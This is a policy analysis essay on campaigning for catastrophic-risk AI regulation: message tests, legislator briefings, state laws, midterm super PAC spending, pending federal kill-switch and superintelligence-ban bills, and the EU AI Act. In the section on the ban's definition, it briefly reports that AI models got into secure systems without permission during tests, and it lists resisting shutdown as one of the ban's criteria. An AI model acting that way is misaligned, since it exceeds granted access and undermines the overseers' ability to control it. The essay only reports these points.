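The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that people may respond more to who gives a warning than to its content. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, showed voters quotes about AI from well-known people with the names removed. That is a fair way to test the wording, but campaigners can't learn from it who should deliver the message. A test of the messenger would attribute the same warning to Geoffrey Hinton, an AI executive, a Republican senator or a Democratic one. Such a test would be especially useful now that the president has called the danger a hoax, because voters may take their cue from him.

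Campaigners are already paying online creators to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video ControlAI paid another creator to make received 1.6 million. Creators can reach far more people, but view counts don't measure whether any viewers were persuaded.

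### Do briefings persuade legislators?

ControlAI also briefs legislators in person. In May 2025 one of its staff wrote that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and by December more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The group presents this support as evidence that briefings work. Its campaigner in Canada had similar success.

The meetings very likely had some effect, since few legislators would have signed a statement they had never heard of. But neither ControlAI nor any similar group seems to have published a comparison of the legislators it briefed with those it didn't. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who decline, and some would have signed after a short email.

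An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a group offers briefings to 100 legislators chosen at random. Forty accept, and 20 of them sign a statement, so the group could truthfully say that half of the legislators it briefed signed. Suppose it sends another 100 legislators only a letter with the same statement, and 12 sign. Offering a briefing then gained 8 signatures per 100 legislators, which is worthwhile but much less than "half" suggests.

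A campaign group could run this test at little cost. It can't meet everyone in the same month anyway, so it could choose at random whom to invite first. It should then compare everyone it invited, including those who declined, with everyone it hadn't yet invited. Speeches, questions to ministers and votes would be better measures than signatures.

Political scientists have measured how information affects legislators' real votes on other subjects. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random half of the legislators in New Mexico's lower house the results of a poll in their own districts about a spending plan. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The result suggests that a briefing might work better if it included local opinion on AI as well as an explanation of the danger.

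### Should campaigners state the extreme risk plainly?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. A law prompted by a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide might require tests before release, outside audits and liability for damage, all of which could help with more dangerous models. They accept that the law might only set an age limit. Even an audit requirement would do little about loss of control if it covered only harm to children, so someone has to explain the larger danger to lawmakers.

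Campaigns can also lose people's trust. A parent who joins a child safety campaign and later learns that its organisers mainly fear extinction may feel used, and opponents would exploit this, as they did with the report that a communications firm had helped Coxon. If organisers talk openly about extinction instead, people may stop listening. The senior Democrat who complained about "extreme predictions" was also describing a loss of trust.

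Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 59% of American respondents agreed with the one-sentence May 2023 statement about extinction risk from AI, and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, which was the most common reason. A proposal that doesn't compete with the issues they care about may persuade these people more than further proof that AI is dangerous.

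Warnings could also make people fatalistic, since someone who believes that AI will kill everyone whatever governments do has no reason to call a senator. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, though, a frightening message about AI catastrophe and a hopeful one both increased support for regulation compared with no message, so fear didn't make people give up. The frightening message raised people's sense of the risk most, but the hopeful one increased support more, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. That is a good reason to follow a warning with a step that a government could take.

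Support also depends on how a proposal is worded. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the description. The least popular version was national security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what many specialists want.

For a mass petition, the evidence supports starting with jobs or children. It is a much weaker guide to what to tell legislators, because nobody ranked messages by their effect on them. The one large reaction in Congress followed an unusually blunt warning of extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that such warnings distract people from present harms. Campaigners can start with the harm their audience already knows and also say plainly what they fear most.

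### What researchers haven't tested

The studies by Field, by Kestin and Soares, and by Trippenbach and colleagues each measured opinions in a single sitting, so nobody knows whether the Harvard audience was still more worried a month later. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still there three months later. Researchers could do the same with conversations about AI risk and survey people again after three months.

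Even less is known about whether messages change the minds of political elites. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers survey elites less often than the public or AI experts, and experiments on them are rarer still. Officials hear from lobbyists on both sides and have to defend their views in public, so a message that persuades people in an online panel may have no effect on them.

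Hardly any of these studies recorded what people did. A campaign group with a large mailing list could measure this by sending its members different messages at random and counting how many call their representative. If 2% call after a message about extinction and 3% after one about jobs, the group would need about 3,800 people for each message to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many people as Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed in total, but small compared with the audience of a video with 1.6 million views.

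## When does concern turn into binding rules?

In September 2025, 80% of American adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to guard against catastrophe. California, New York and the European Union had such laws, but the two states passed theirs only after removing the strictest parts.

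### How often do majorities get what they want?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) compared opinion on 39 policies with the law in each state. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though it did so more often on issues that got a lot of attention.

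In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page checked whether 1,779 proposed changes in US national policy happened within four years. Changes that 80% of the public wanted happened about 43% of the time. After Gilens and Page accounted for what rich people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's opinion made almost no difference. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion counted. Where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time.

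So Gallup's 80% doesn't mean that anything will happen. It may also overstate demand for new laws, because someone can want the government to "maintain" rules without wanting Congress to write new ones.

### Why a popular measure can fail

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate voted on background checks for more gun sales. About nine in ten Americans supported the idea. The measure got 54 votes out of 100 and failed, because it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a final vote. The usual explanation for the opposition is that some gun owners vote on gun policy alone, while most supporters of background checks don't.

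AI also ranks low among voters' priorities. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI from a list as their most important issue and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second.

The companies that would have to pay for safety rules are much better organised than the voters who worry about AI. Suppose a rule is worth $10 to each of 260 million adults and costs five companies $200 million each. The public gains $2.6 billion and the companies lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a $10 benefit. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and it applies to many industries.

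Opponents also need to stop a federal bill at only one stage. It has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and party leaders can decline to schedule a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their regular policy lunch on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The party's second-ranking senator, John Barrasso, said he saw no solution that was "going to have a vote".

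Governments can also respond to public worry with a symbolic gesture. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that such gestures calm the public while organised groups get what they want. For example, polls in the early 1980s showed large majorities in favour of the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. In May 1983 the US House passed a freeze resolution that did not bind the government, and later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile.

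### What the states took out

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Besides the safety plans and liability already described, it would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down. Before the final vote, legislators dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models, regardless of their use, and could give false reassurance about smaller ones.

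Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, and Newsom signed it. Large developers must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. The bill left out the liability and shutdown duties of SB 1047, and Wiener removed an audit requirement along the way. (California passed a separate law on AI auditors in September 2026.)

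New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after it passed the legislature. The version that legislators approved in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office. The law takes effect in January 2027.

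| Measure | Outcome | What lawmakers dropped | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, 2024 | A new agency, perjury charges, some power to sue before harm | Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, some Democrats in Congress |
| SB 53 (California) | Law, 2025 | Liability, shutdown duty, audits | Business groups such as the state chamber of commerce |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, 2025 | Ban on releasing dangerous models, most of the fines | Technology trade groups, investors behind Leading the Future |

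Neither law lets a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. They mostly require disclosure, which many of the companies had already promised voluntarily. The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

Still, disclosure can matter. A company that publishes a safety plan can get into legal trouble for ignoring it, and incident reports would make it harder to hide a break-in for months. States also borrow from one another's laws, and Illinois legislators took up their own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. This is one reason the industry wants a federal law to override state laws (pre-emption).

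### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. According to AP, the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves open the possibility of later regulation. The signers thus accepted outside audits, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act had left out, but courts cannot enforce the promise. Supporters of regulation said that leaving safety to the companies was an unacceptable risk.

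The accord fits Edelman's idea of a gesture rather well. It came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when pressure on the White House was high, and Trump had been encouraging the industry to police itself. But if it was meant to end the demand for legislation, it had not done so by December, when AP reported that several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress.

A voluntary promise can also be the first step towards a law. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their most powerful models. The next year, SB 53 made this compulsory for large developers in California. Legislators could also make the accord's auditors compulsory, and companies that had already signed the accord would find it awkward to call the requirement unworkable.

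### More than $110 million

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future says it wants a "consistent national regulatory framework" in the announcement of its first advertisements (Leading the Future, 2025). Its affiliated nonprofit opposes state rules and supports federal pre-emption, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The other network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Most of the results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published in the week of the election.

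| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

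(Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The company stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, so the $63 million is not simply Anthropic's.)

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% against 59%), but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without help. According to an analysis of federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Both groups had spent most heavily in the primaries, where $21.3 million of their $50.7 million went to a single contest in New York.

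That contest was over Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a state legislator. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes how Leading the Future made him its first target, which initially raised his profile. He lost in June. Other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI law can end a career, although Public First spent nearly twice as much defending him as Leading the Future spent attacking him. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

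We can learn little about what voters think of AI from the advertisements, because many were about something else. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two that Leading the Future's network paid for. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The money also doesn't reliably buy agreement. The Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, now wants federal guardrails. In Florida the group spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and came out in favour of state AI rules. Donors may get a hearing instead. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign organisation ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The member or chief of staff attended in 12.5% of offices when the organisation described the attendees as donors,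 compared with 2.4% when it called them constituents. A hearing is often enough for a group that mainly wants to stop or soften a bill.

Olson's argument fits AI less well than most industries, because part of the AI industry funds supporters of strict rules. If Anthropic changed its position on regulation, those supporters would lose much of their funding.

### What were the midterms about?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They gained Senate seats in states including Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Kansas, and Kansas had last elected a Democratic senator 94 years earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Ken Paxton to Mike Collins* (2026). A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina to support the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp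 and Wendler quote Democrats and campaigners who saw the results as a verdict on the AI industry.

The best evidence for this reading is an exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm doesn't name the poll, but it is almost certainly the one by CBS News. CBS reports in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that "AI data centers", a narrower subject than AI, were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

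Calling an issue a major factor is also easy, since voters could choose as many as they liked. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News's overview of the results (2026). When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. About six in ten said that Trump, whose approval stood at 38%, was a factor. Democrats would very probably have gained seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

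Opposition to a data centre seldom has much to do with catastrophe. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, residents complain about noise, property values, and electricity and water use. Job losses are a separate worry. In a February 2026 poll by the US firm Cygnal (2026), 62% of voters thought AI eliminated more jobs than it created, and 9% thought the opposite. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, an answer that could reflect any of these worries. The exit-poll results don't show how many people voted because they feared an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

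Worry about data centres quickly turned into binding rules. Voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting them, many on the same day as the congressional elections. They could vote on the rules directly, so they didn't have to wait for a committee or weigh AI against issues such as food prices. Six days after the elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits for building projects and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Catastrophic AI risk differs from data centres because there is no local building site to oppose and no city can deal with it alone.

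Some winners campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, re-elected by a wide margin, used his victory speech to talk about technology leaders who build bunkers while warning of extinction. Wiener will enter the House in January. Several others who ran against data centres will now have to vote on bills about frontier models, so the election may affect catastrophic risk even if few voters had it in mind.

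### What was pending in December

AP reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas should become law. These were among the main proposals.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency, override state laws on AI development for three years |
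| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers able to shut down their systems, let the government order it |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require a switch that companies control |
| Testing bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
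| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new department has written rules |

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", a stronger power than SB 53 or the RAISE Act gives anyone. In return, federal pre-emption would prevent states from going further for three years. For someone worried about catastrophe, this may be a good trade only if the secretary is willing to use the power, and an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax might never use it.

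The superintelligence ban's definition is a problem because it could cover systems that already exist, depending on how many of its criteria a model has to meet. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secure systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Models in 2026 had already gotten into secure systems without permission during tests. The ban's sponsors may intend to cover existing systems, but many other supporters of a ban probably don't. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, wanted "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

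Crowell & Moring also thought Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before the session ended. The annual defence bill was the obvious place to add such limits, because Congress passes it every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. Export limits would slow Chinese developers but impose no safety duties on American ones.

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing a wider AI bill would be impossible before the midterms, and probably until the new Congress meets.

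### Counting the votes

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter AI rules, puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. The figures below assume that he is right and that every Democrat supports a bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 250 | 0 |
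| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 |

Winning the votes of four Republican senators seems possible, since Hawley and Kennedy already sponsor bills. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and more than a fifth of House Republicans to vote against their own president. Most Republican voters want stricter regulation, but the party's members of Congress have to survive primaries, in which Trump's endorsement is valuable. About nine in ten of the candidates he endorsed in contested primaries that year won.

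Some Democrats will also vote no. Leading the Future backed several, including Jimmy Panetta of California, who stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" after the election.

A bill that Trump would sign is easier to imagine, but it might do little about catastrophe. According to AP, the framework that the White House sent Congress in March covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education.

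Democrats can do some things without the president's signature. From January they will control the committees and can make executives answer questions under oath. They can add money for government testing of AI to a budget bill, and the Senate can reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Wiblin recommends all of these but thinks they fall far short of what is needed. He thinks Congress won't have a veto-proof majority without another shock at least as great as the events of the summer. This is a guess, but an understandable one given how many votes it takes to override a veto.

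### Sanders and Bannon

On 15 September, Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. They disagree about almost everything apart from AI. The left has long distrusted technology billionaires, and some religious and nationalist conservatives fear what AI will do to families, workers and human dignity.

Alliances like this are often better at blocking proposals than passing them, since people can reject the same proposal for different reasons. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from Trump's budget bill, after objections from Republican governors, child-safety groups and Democrats. The vote kept SB 53 and the RAISE Act possible, but its supporters didn't have to agree on what the rules should say.

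The leading sponsors of the superintelligence ban are all on the left, and the ban would create a new federal department, which conservatives who distrust Washington may find hard to accept. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on narrower bills about testing, shutdown and liability. A popular figure like Bannon may help most by making it safer for Republican legislators to support those bills.

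### Europe's different order

The EU's AI Act began as a proposal in April 2021, mainly about uses such as hiring, credit and policing. When ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament could add duties for general-purpose models to the existing draft. France, Germany and Italy objected to these duties in November 2023 and asked for self-regulation instead. No single leader could veto the law, but the three countries have nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more country to block it. They accepted a compromise.

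The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company of Anthropic's size, that would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's limit for a single violation.

Companies and several governments complained that the rest of the law was too burdensome, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. In July 2026 the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties are largely rules against discrimination and other present harms. The duties that deal with catastrophic risk had already been in force for almost a year when the EU announced the delay.
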